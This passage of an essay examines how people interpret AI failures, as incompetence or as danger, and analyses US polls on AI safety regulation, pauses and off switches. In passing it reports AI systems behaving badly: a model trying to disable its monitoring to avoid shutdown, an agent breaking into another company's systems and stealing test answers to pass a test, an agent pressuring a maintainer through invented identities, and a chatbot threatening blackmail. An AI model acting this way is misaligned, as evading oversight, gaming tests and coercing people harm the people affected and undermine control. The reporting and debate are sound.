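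Newton's best evidence came from the psychologist Gary Marcus's lists of arithmetic and everyday reasoning problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models got wrong. By 2023, GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Newton also pointed to OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When the model was led to believe that its actions were monitored and that it would be shut down, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of trials. He thought this was probably no reason to panic, since OpenAI had let the model act freely.

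Gary Marcus, one of the best-known collectors of AI's mistakes, holds both fears. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he objected to the whole division, saying Newton had wrongly assumed that a stupid AI can't be dangerous. He argued that a model blind to facts can produce propaganda, and one that invents things could help to aim weapons. He would bet heavily that language models were running into diminishing returns, but he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it," and he called for a global treaty.

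Marcus also disputed what the improved test results meant. He argued that developers may have trained newer models on his published examples, in which case a model could answer those questions and still fail on slight variations. That is a fair warning about old test questions. But he also wrote that none of GPT-3's general weaknesses, including mathematical reasoning, had been robustly solved, and this is no longer true of mathematics. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a previously open problem about the limits of efficient computation that specialists had worked on for years.

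In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. According to a March commentary in Fortune (2026), most people weren't too worried because they knew the chatbot couldn't carry out the threat. "Now it can," the commentary continued, because an AI agent can do anything a person could do on a computer. That overstates how reliable agents are, but people who laughed at the 2023 threat because the chatbot couldn't act on it would have less reason to laugh at the same threat from an agent.

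Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so its makers can't choose or even know what it will pursue. They therefore treat strange behavior in a weak system as an early sign of a problem that would be fatal in a superhuman one. This inference holds only if AI becomes vastly more capable before its makers learn to correct such behavior. Critics can doubt that this will happen even if they accept that today's methods are crude.

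### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the idea that AI is useless and the idea that it is slipping beyond control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies transform society over decades because people and organizations take time to adopt them.

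In their account, failures help to explain the delay. They describe software from the health records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One cause was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Errors like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require caution too. They therefore see a failure as a reason for institutions to move slowly, as most already do, rather than as proof that AI is worthless or a step toward catastrophe.

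Narayanan and Kapoor don't want readers to be reassured when AI models disappoint. Interest in their essay surged after many people felt let down by OpenAI's GPT-5, which they called strange in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow change even if AI's abilities grow quickly, so a model's performance is no reason to accept or reject their view.

They did predict that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The forecasting prediction has narrowly held so far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems were in a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. In spring 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

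One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The incidents of 2026 suggest another objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that risks arise when organizations deploy AI, not while they develop it, and that this gives society time to respond. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before any customer was involved. A defender could answer that connecting an agent to outside computers is already a kind of deployment, and that ordinary security measures should have contained it. In that case, the time for society to respond starts well before a product's release.

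### Four interpretations of the same incidents

The OpenAI escape that alarmed Engagious's focus groups came to light in July 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face reported a cyberattack to the FBI without knowing who was behind it. The attacker turned out to be an agent powered by two OpenAI models. The agent had gone unnoticed for days while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

Soares called the attack "GPT's first felony." In The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, he argued that the agent had shown it would take useful resources. This time it took internet access, but a later system might take computing power or recruit people to help it. The journalist who interviewed him had first met him in May and decided not to write about his warnings, which seemed premature at best. The incidents changed the journalist's mind, so they affected news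 coverage as well as expert opinion.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport attributes the misbehavior of AI agents to human negligence. He explains that these agents run in a loop, sometimes for days without supervision. A program prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports the result and prompts the model again. The model produces a plausible step, which may not be an acceptable one. For example, stealing the answers to a test is a plausible way to pass it. Newport compares the setup to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog. If the dog damages the neighbors' cars, the owner is to blame for attaching it. He says other powerful systems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, never behave this way, and concludes that companies should stop building agents around language models.

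Newport and Soares disagree less than their language suggests. Both think the company set loose a capable system whose actions it couldn't predict. A reader who commented on Newport's post made a similar point by citing the "paperclip maximizer," a thought experiment in which an AI causes disaster without rebelling, by faithfully pursuing the goal its makers gave it. Newport and Soares disagree about whether the problem comes from one bad design or will persist as AI improves. If companies switched to other designs and the incidents stopped without the systems losing much ability, that would support Newport.

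Others objected mainly to the wording. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, argues that words like "escape" and "hallucinate" make AI sound like a person and so let companies avoid responsibility for faulty products. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." This is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's account of its July test, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer. The institute said such deception had appeared "without specific prompting." But an agent's maker can still be responsible when the agent does something nobody asked for, just as a dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does.

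The institute had made the main facts of that test public by August 7, when Ahmed's article appeared, well before its detailed October report. People polled in September could already have heard about the test.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers a calmer reading of the Hugging Face attack. It takes the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that accidents in very complex systems are inevitable even under flawless management. The article compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's runaway program that infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm did limited damage and led to the creation of an emergency response team, which started with four part-time workers and took years to build up. The article argues that mild accidents are valuable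 because people can study them.

On this reading, an alarming event can have a reassuring result if institutions learn from it. The article acknowledges that Perrow himself suggested society might redesign or abandon some accident-prone technologies. The next accident also may not be mild, and people may not recognize it as a warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* cautions that signs of lost control in products already on sale are often dismissed as "glitches."

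### Whether fear works as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. As Raji and colleagues summarize his argument, critics believe a company's boasts about its product and warn that the product is frighteningly effective. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, became notorious for supposedly manipulating voters through their personalities, but its personality scores were "barely better than chance."

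Vice applied the idea to AI in a podcast, suggesting that people who say a technology could ruin us are usually selling something. On this theory, fear helps sell the product by making it seem powerful. Newport alleges that AI companies find it good business to keep the public "scared instead of angry," because fear distracts people from the companies' carelessness. Someone who believes either theory may discount a company's warning about its own AI, but only the first gives any reason to think the AI is weak.

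A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false. In 2026, some of the evidence came from outside the companies that would benefit. Hugging Face reported the attack before anyone publicly connected it to OpenAI, and a government institute reported the British case. The Star adds that Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos models from general release because of their hacking ability, and that the US government temporarily barred foreign nationals from using them. Such restrictions limit sales, so they would be an expensive way to advertise. The charge of criti-hype is therefore more convincing as a criticism of how companies describe incidents than as a reason to doubt that the incidents happened.

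The political scientist Dave Karpf distrusts the sales talk without dismissing the technology. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, a reply to Newton's essay, he argues that the technology is real but the excitement around it is artificial.

Most Americans don't seem to believe that AI leaders warn about existential risk as a marketing stunt. Landymore reports that 26% of respondents in Politico's September 2026 poll believed this. The published figure doesn't show how many of them also feared AI. Some may think both that the leaders are cynical and that the danger is real.

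### Counting what people say

Researchers use content analysis to find out which interpretations are most common. They collect a large set of texts, define categories, label each text and count the results. Increasingly, an AI model labels the texts and people check a sample of the labels.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They began with 178,172 links from recognized news sites but could download only 31,252 articles, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 12,385 articles that described at least one negative effect of AI, then sorted those effects into seven categories, and an article could count toward several.

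| Type of risk | Share of American articles |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

The category for safety, failures and limitations covers both AI that is too weak for its job and AI with dangerous abilities, so the totals can't show which fear got more coverage. In the articles themselves, Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning American outlets tended to stress AI's lack of ability and robustness, while right-leaning outlets stressed mass harm, extinction and loss of control. They gave examples of this contrast but didn't count how often it appeared. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets.

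Social media captures what people write without a journalist's help. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) searched 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 that a Google AI model classified as describing harm from AI. Complaints grew about agents breaching privacy and security, employers adopting AI too early and companies discontinuing AI companions. The complaints about employers suggest a fear of incompetence, while those about agents could reflect either fear. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which sells AI, though they are releasing summaries of the posts for others to examine.

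The study's method would miss many jokes, such as one-liners above a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake, because it excluded comments and posts shorter than 50 words. It included hypothetical dangers only if the writer expressed distress such as anxiety or dread, which leaves out calm arguments about future risk. The data also end just before the July incidents.

The labels contain errors too. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that the model had classified as describing AI harm and 50 that it had rejected. Fifteen of the accepted posts did not describe AI harm, and one of the rejected posts did. They report that the model caught 97% of the relevant posts in this check, but overall it rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If one in 50 of the roughly five million rejected posts was relevant, the model missed about 100,000 and caught closer to 80% of all relevant posts. This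 estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single missed post, but it shows how checking equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts can overstate how well a model finds something uncommon.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), the nearest thing to a count of jokes about AI, examined 1,154 posts by software developers about "slop," meaning low-quality AI output. Of the 978 posts that received at least one label, 155 (16%) were sarcastic. Sarcasm appeared most often alongside complaints about AI's limitations and about the pressures that lead people to produce slop. It expressed annoyance rather than a sense of safety. Some technically minded skeptics do enjoy AI's mistakes, however. Willison (2024) accepts a description of himself as one of a group who find it fun to highlight AI's "weird output."

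None of these studies counts how often people treat the same failures as jokes, product faults or signs of danger. A study of this would need to collect posts and articles about particular incidents, including short replies, and let coders give each text more than one label, because a joke about Claude inventing a murder witness could also be a complaint about Anthropic.

Even a perfect count would describe what people say in public, which can differ from what audiences believe. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024. It finds recurring disputes over whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and over whether to slow its development. It treats these as disputes between "frames," shared ways of making sense of events, and quotes a sociological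 distinction that framing is "a form of public culture, while interpretation is private."

A few enthusiastic users can write thousands of posts, and most readers write none. Reddit's users are also younger, more male and more educated than the public, and journalists favor what is new. Readers may reject an article's framing or remember only the event. In the coverage that Allaham and colleagues examined, right-leaning outlets emphasized catastrophe more, yet by September 2026 liberals were considerably more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending the human race. The coverage may have changed after 2024, or readers may have taken their cues from politicians. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to go beyond counting articles and ask the same people what they had read and what they concluded from it.

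## What the fears mean for support for safety regulation

Large majorities of Americans want safety regulation of AI, whichever pollster asks them. It is much harder to tell whether they want it because AI makes mistakes, because it may become uncontrollable, or for some other reason. Pollsters usually don't ask people why they support a policy, and some of their questions mention a danger that respondents may not have had in mind.

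### What the AI Policy Institute asked

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 10–11, 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. The institute campaigns for regulation. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about "the urgent need for public oversight of AI" to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. The institute's sister organization, the AI Policy Network, builds support for legislation.

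AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of the survey's main questions, each of which made respondents choose between two policies. Under "regulatory guardrails," companies would have to apply "safety measures and security standards" to their most advanced models. Those models would need protections against extreme risks, such as people using AI to make bioweapons or AI "evading human control." Under "no regulation," users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity and developers would face no new rules. A ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved they would be safe.

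| Choice | Preferred the first policy | Preferred the second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was guardrails. A pollster who asked only one of these questions could report that Americans want a ban or that they reject one, depending on the question. Because 66% preferred guardrails to a ban and 63% preferred a ban to no regulation, at least 29% must have held both preferences.

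The three pairs in these questions contain no argument against guardrails, and only the guardrails option names dangers that it would prevent. The institute nevertheless writes that the questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached."

Respondents had also read about extreme risks long before they reached these choices, because the survey's first question about AI mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Later, 84% agreed with a single statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. Someone who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it had no way to say so.

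Even more respondents (86%) agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Only 6% disagreed.

None of the policy questions mentions AI making mistakes or giving false information. The survey is therefore evidence that people support rules after reading about misuse and loss of control, but it can't show how much the fear of incompetence adds to that support.

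### Eight ways of asking about oversight

The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| What respondents supported | Dangers named in the question | Support | Opposition, or preference for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | 59% | 23% |
| Government-led rather than company-led standards | Unspecified risks to the public and national security | 62% | 24% |
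| A formal safety review before release | "Serious risks" | 65% | 19% |
| Required rather than voluntary review | None | 65% | 22% |
| A review like the one for new drugs, rather than light-touch oversight | None | 68% | 20% |
| More focus on safety review than on AI's opportunities | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, threats to infrastructure | 69% | 19% |
| Required safety tests before release | Use as a weapon, large-scale harm | 71% | 13% |
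| Guardrails rather than no regulation | Bioweapons, loss of human control | 78% | 8% |

Average support was 69% for the four questions that named specific dangers and 65% for the other four. The questions about the most and least popular proposals both mentioned bioweapons. Naming an extreme risk in the question therefore doesn't seem to explain the majorities. However, this comparison can't rule out an effect of the survey's opening question, which everyone read. The institute could have tested for that effect by asking half the sample about regulation before mentioning any danger.

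The alternative offered seems to matter more. Only 8% chose no regulation, but between 19% and 24% chose company-led standards, voluntary review, light-touch oversight or a focus on AI's opportunities. About a fifth of likely voters seem to prefer a lighter approach, and the headline result of 78% to 8% does not show most of them.

One chart heading in the report also wrongly puts Republican support at 65% or more for every oversight measure tested. The AI Policy Institute's own detailed results show 62% for required review and 61% for government-led standards, which are still clear majorities.

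### Data centers

The institute used the same method to ask about local data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep new ones out of their community. This fell to 38% when the alternative was data centers whose AI systems had to follow safety, security and transparency rules, with worker protections such as retraining. The institute concluded that voters most clearly oppose data centers without rules.

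Other evidence suggests that many people have different objections. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% opposed a local AI data center in Quinnipiac University's March poll, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use. Rules that keep an AI system under human control would not address either concern.

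The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between its spring and summer surveys in 2026. Over the same four months, the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. If people opposed data centers mainly because AI lacked rules, both shares would probably have risen roughly together.

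The 19-point fall in the institute's survey shows that some people will accept a data center in exchange for rules on AI, but not that those rules would satisfy them if the choice also included electricity bills and water.

### Pollsters that don't campaign for regulation

Other pollsters also find majority support for regulation. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9% opposed it. In addition, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI.

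In a Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In a Fox News poll, 80% of registered voters put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). Support was much lower in Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024), where respondents read an argument for each side and could choose neither side.

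| Poll | Choice | For stricter rules or more caution | For fewer rules or more speed | In between, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow AI | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules, or develop AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Protect the public, or promote innovation | 80% | 19% | 1% |
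| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Government has done too little or too much to regulate AI | 68% | 8% | 23% |
| Rutgers, summer 2026 | Strict regulation, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| Verasight, January 2024 | Slow AI down or speed it up | 47% | 24% | 29% |

Question wording explains much of the variation in support. Someone who wants moderate rules can easily support "independent safety standards" but may hesitate to call for the "strict" regulation that Rutgers asked about. The public looks more divided when the less cautious choice has an attractive purpose, such as innovation. A middle option also draws people away from both sides. In the Annenberg survey, for example, 22% said the government had done about the right amount.

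The AI Policy Institute's results are similar to those of pollsters with no stake in the answer, so its campaigning probably didn't create the majority for regulation. The campaigning does affect what the institute emphasizes and which questions it asks, and the choice of question can change the result. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of Americans in a 2023 academic survey thought AI development was too fast, while 72% in a poll by the institute preferred to slow it down. Someone who thinks the pace is fine can still prefer it slower when the only other choice is faster.

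The pollsters disagree more about how much the political parties differ. The institute calls partisan differences "negligible," and Democrats (88%) and Republicans (83%) nearly agree on the off switch. Rutgers likewise found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. But in the Annenberg survey, 80% of Democrats and only 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar 22-point gap on the pace of AI in a September AP-NORC poll.

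Respondents to the Annenberg question judged what the government had done while a Republican administration was in office. A Republican can want an off switch and still be reluctant to say the president has done too little. That would explain why the parties agree about possible rules but disagree about the current situation.

### Setting rules, slowing down or stopping

People can support regulating AI without wanting to stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A CBS News poll the same month similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

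Pauses look much more popular when the question offers no moderate alternative. Future of Life Institute (2025), a survey by the group that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Many who favored a pause might have chosen "slow down" if given Quinnipiac's options.

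In an AI Policy Institute survey, 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them," but only 21% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to guardrails. These answers can look inconsistent. At least 48% of respondents must have both agreed with the statement and chosen guardrails.

These views are compatible if people think AI could become considerably more powerful than it was in June 2026 without being smarter than humans. They may also have read "guardrails" as a way of making companies demonstrate control. Or they may have agreed with a statement that sounded reasonable without noticing that it would prohibit something. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so the 82% isn't good evidence that most voters want companies to stop.

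### Perceived risk, trust and support for limits

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used regression to find out which attitudes go with support for regulation among 1,098 American adults surveyed between May and July 2023. Regression estimates how closely each attitude tracks support among people whose other attitudes are similar.

Two scales measured support for policy. The slowdown scale averaged answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The ban scale covered bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centers big enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The measure of perceived risk averaged agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the United States, and future generations.

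Bullock and colleagues first modeled support using only demographics, politics and exposure to AI, which explained 6% to 8% of the variation. They then added trust, and finally perceived risk. They estimated the equations for slowdowns and bans together because people who were unusually supportive of one tended to be unusually supportive of the other too.

| Predictor | Slowdown, before adding risk | Ban, before adding risk | Slowdown, with risk | Ban, with risk |
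|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor of support for both slowdowns and bans. Each coefficient is the predicted change in support, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Someone who scored 1.6 points higher than another on the seven-point risk scale would be expected to score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowdowns and 1.0 points higher on support for bans.

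The risk scale doesn't separate the two fears. Extinction clearly belongs with the fear of overcapability, but AI could harm people through a wrong diagnosis, a scam or an uncontrollable machine. Bullock and colleagues take the result to show that worry about AI making "critical errors" predicts support for regulation, but none of the scale's four statements mentions errors.

Distrust of AI systems is somewhat closer to the fear of incompetence, because people who think chatbots and robots make mistakes will probably say they don't trust them. The link between distrust of AI and support for limits shrank by more than half in an analysis that controlled for perceived risk. Distrust may lead people to see AI as dangerous and therefore to want limits, or fear may come first and make people distrust everything about AI. A single survey can't show which comes first.

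Distrust of AI predicted support for slowdowns and bans about equally, while perceived risk predicted support for bans more strongly than support for slowdowns. This would fit the idea that fear of powerful AI matters most for the strictest policies, but the question wording may have contributed. Agreeing with any statement on the risk and ban scales raised the score, so people who tend to agree with anything would score high on both. The slowdown scale included a statement against regulation, which partly corrects for this tendency.

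The survey is also poor evidence of public support for other policies. It didn't ask about disclosure, testing, human review or off switches, and the researchers note that its focus on AI risks may have influenced people's answers.

### Which fear goes with which policy

Indirect evidence suggests only a loose link between fearing AI errors and supporting disclosure, testing and human review, or between fearing powerful AI and supporting pauses and off switches. No published survey appears to measure both fears and support for all of these policies in the same people.

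About the same majority favors caution whether the question is about mistakes, power or national rivalry. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, rather than rush and risk mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which about 80% preferred careful development to manage AI's risks, and about 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

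Gallup's results allow a more direct test for one kind of error. Overall, 31% of people trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions. Vigers and Lall report that this share was 30% among people who wanted to keep safety rules and 56% among those who preferred speed. The link between distrust and support for regulation looks weaker than this gap suggests when the percentages are reversed to show how many people at each level of trust want safety rules.

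In the sample, 80% wanted to keep the safety rules, and 30% of that group trusted AI to be fair, so about 24% of all adults held both views. People who trusted AI were therefore almost as likely to want the rules as those who didn't (77% versus 81%). Losing trust in AI's fairness may turn some people away from rapid development, but it can explain only a little of the majority support for rules.

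The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey also found support for regulation among people who weren't pessimistic about AI in general. In that survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but only 39% expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, so at least 28% of adults must have wanted more regulation without expecting a negative effect. Heavy users were far less pessimistic than non-users, yet 63% of them thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users.

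Support for an off switch also seems to extend well beyond people who fear for human survival. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 83% of Republicans wanted one, but only 44% of conservatives told YouGov in September that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. These are different samples and slightly different groups, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless many people want an off switch for other reasons, perhaps the same ordinary safety concerns that lead factories to put emergency stop buttons on machines.

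Disclosure is popular too. According to Rutgers, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and 77% wanted schools to disclose when it evaluates students. Fewer than 6% disagreed. Disclosure can help a rejected applicant challenge a mistake, which fits the fear of incompetence. But someone who thinks machines shouldn't judge people, however accurately, would also want to know when one does.

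Testing appeals to people with either fear. A hospital might test whether an AI misses tumors, while a government might test whether it can help make a weapon. The institute's questions were about the second kind of test, so the support it found is weak evidence of what people who mainly want AI to stop making mistakes think.

Fear of competing with AI may lead to different demands. An off switch would do little for people with this fear, because the AI that takes their jobs may be working as its makers intended. The AP-NORC poll found that Americans were about as likely to want the government to prioritize protecting workers as keeping AI under human control. Bullock and colleagues cite Heinrich and Witko (2024), who found that messages about AI replacing jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

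A better study would ask the same people about each fear and each policy, then estimate the following equation separately for every policy:

*S* = *a* + *bE* + *cP* + *d*(*E* × *P*) + controls

*S* is support for the policy, *E* is fear of errors and *P* is fear of powerful AI, with both fears measured from their averages. The controls should include trust in companies and government. If people match policies to fears, fear of errors should predict support for disclosure more strongly than fear of powerful AI does (*b* > *c*), and the reverse should hold for a pause. A positive *d* would mean that each fear increases support more among people who also hold the other. If *b* and *c* shrink toward zero once the controls are included, distrust may explain much of the support.

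### Whether agreement is cheap

Survey respondents can agree with a safety measure without giving anything up. The AI Policy Institute's off-switch question mentioned no price, delay or lost benefit, and it didn't explain what an off switch would do. The institute's report describes several possibilities, from restricting access to computer chips to cutting a data center's power. It also notes that researchers still consider reliable shutdown an unsolved problem, so respondents supported a guarantee that may be impossible to provide.

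Careless answers explain little of this support. Pew Research Center found that 8% of respondents in its opt-in samples agreed with everything. If the same share had done so in this sample, 85% of the remaining respondents would still have wanted an off switch.

The 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues used asked people both whether they supported government regulation to slow AI and whether they opposed it, which provides another check on the habit of agreeing with survey questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, consistent answers should add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition, a total of 8.30, so the habit seems to have raised each average by about 0.15 points. Without it, average support would have been about 4.75, still above the midpoint of 4.

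Majorities also support safety regulation when questions mention a drawback, and those questions are better evidence. Quinnipiac and Gallup both mentioned slower development. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters in which most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Indifference to the competition does not explain this preference, since 79% in Gallup's survey thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

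Even these costs are vague, though. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or a decade, and respondents don't have to give up a medical treatment or a pay raise. Battiston and colleagues found with their petitions on AI and automation that far more people intend to act than do. Most people in the polls lean toward caution when asked to weigh it against speed, but the polls don't measure how much they would sacrifice for it.

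### Priorities and votes

A majority of voters can want AI regulation without basing their votes on it. In Fox News's May poll, 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In Jain's poll, only 6% placed AI among their top two issues, and this figure is more useful for predicting votes. The two results are compatible because a person can call any number of issues urgent but can choose only two as top priorities.

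The AI Policy Institute stresses that 74% of its respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but respondents could predict this without caring about AI themselves. Earlier in the year, the institute polled competitive House districts and Senate states and found that 81% preferred guardrails to no regulation. Voters who prefer guardrails might still support a candidate who opposes them, and the June survey included no question about this.

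Small groups can still decide close elections. Suppose 2% of voters, who would otherwise have split evenly, choose a candidate because of AI. If three-quarters of them vote for the candidate who favors regulation, that candidate's margin improves by one percentage point. The benefit disappears if both candidates promise similar rules, which is quite possible when the policy is this popular in both parties.

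Data centers may make AI a voting issue for more people than safety does. Fortune reports that data centers featured prominently in major races before the November 2026 midterms. Voters can see a proposed building and their electricity bills, but not a model's safety tests. No published study appears to have measured whether either issue changed votes in those elections, so the effect of both fears on voting is unknown.

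### Rules written by a government people distrust

Many people who want regulation doubt that the government would do it well. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more.

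Some of this distrust may come from people who want more regulation and think the government is doing too little. In March 2026, 74% of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Utah teacher interviewed about the AP-NORC poll complained that the president was letting companies "do whatever they want."

Others would prefer someone other than the government to do the work. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to test its own. People could choose more than one answer, so at least 24% must have wanted independent experts but not the government. Quinnipiac's question, which had the highest support in the comparison above, also specified independent standards. Among the institute's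 eight questions about federal oversight, support was lowest for testing by government experts and for government-led standards.

Most of the institute's respondents favored a role for states in regulating AI. Of them all, 50% wanted states to regulate it until Congress acts, 20% would let states set their own rules, and 16% would stop states from regulating. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52% thought the federal government should take the lead, 15% thought the states should, and 33% weren't sure.

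Bullock and colleagues report that among people with similar trust in companies and AI systems, those who trusted government more were more supportive of slowing or banning AI. Before adjustment for that trust, people who said they trusted governments as part of the AI system were *less* supportive of slowdowns (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust the companies and the technology, which reduced their desire for limits. The adjusted effect of government trust is small (0.08 when measured only by the question about governments as part of the AI system), so distrust of government seems to weaken support for limits only slightly.

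In the AI Policy Institute's survey, most Democrats also supported a safety proposal from a president whose performance they disapproved of. One question described an executive order White House officials were considering, which would create a formal safety review. Among Democrats, 64% supported the review and 94% disapproved of President Trump's performance, so at least 58% did both. They may have been less willing to trust the administration to run the tests, since only 56% of Democrats supported testing by government experts, compared with 65% of Republicans.
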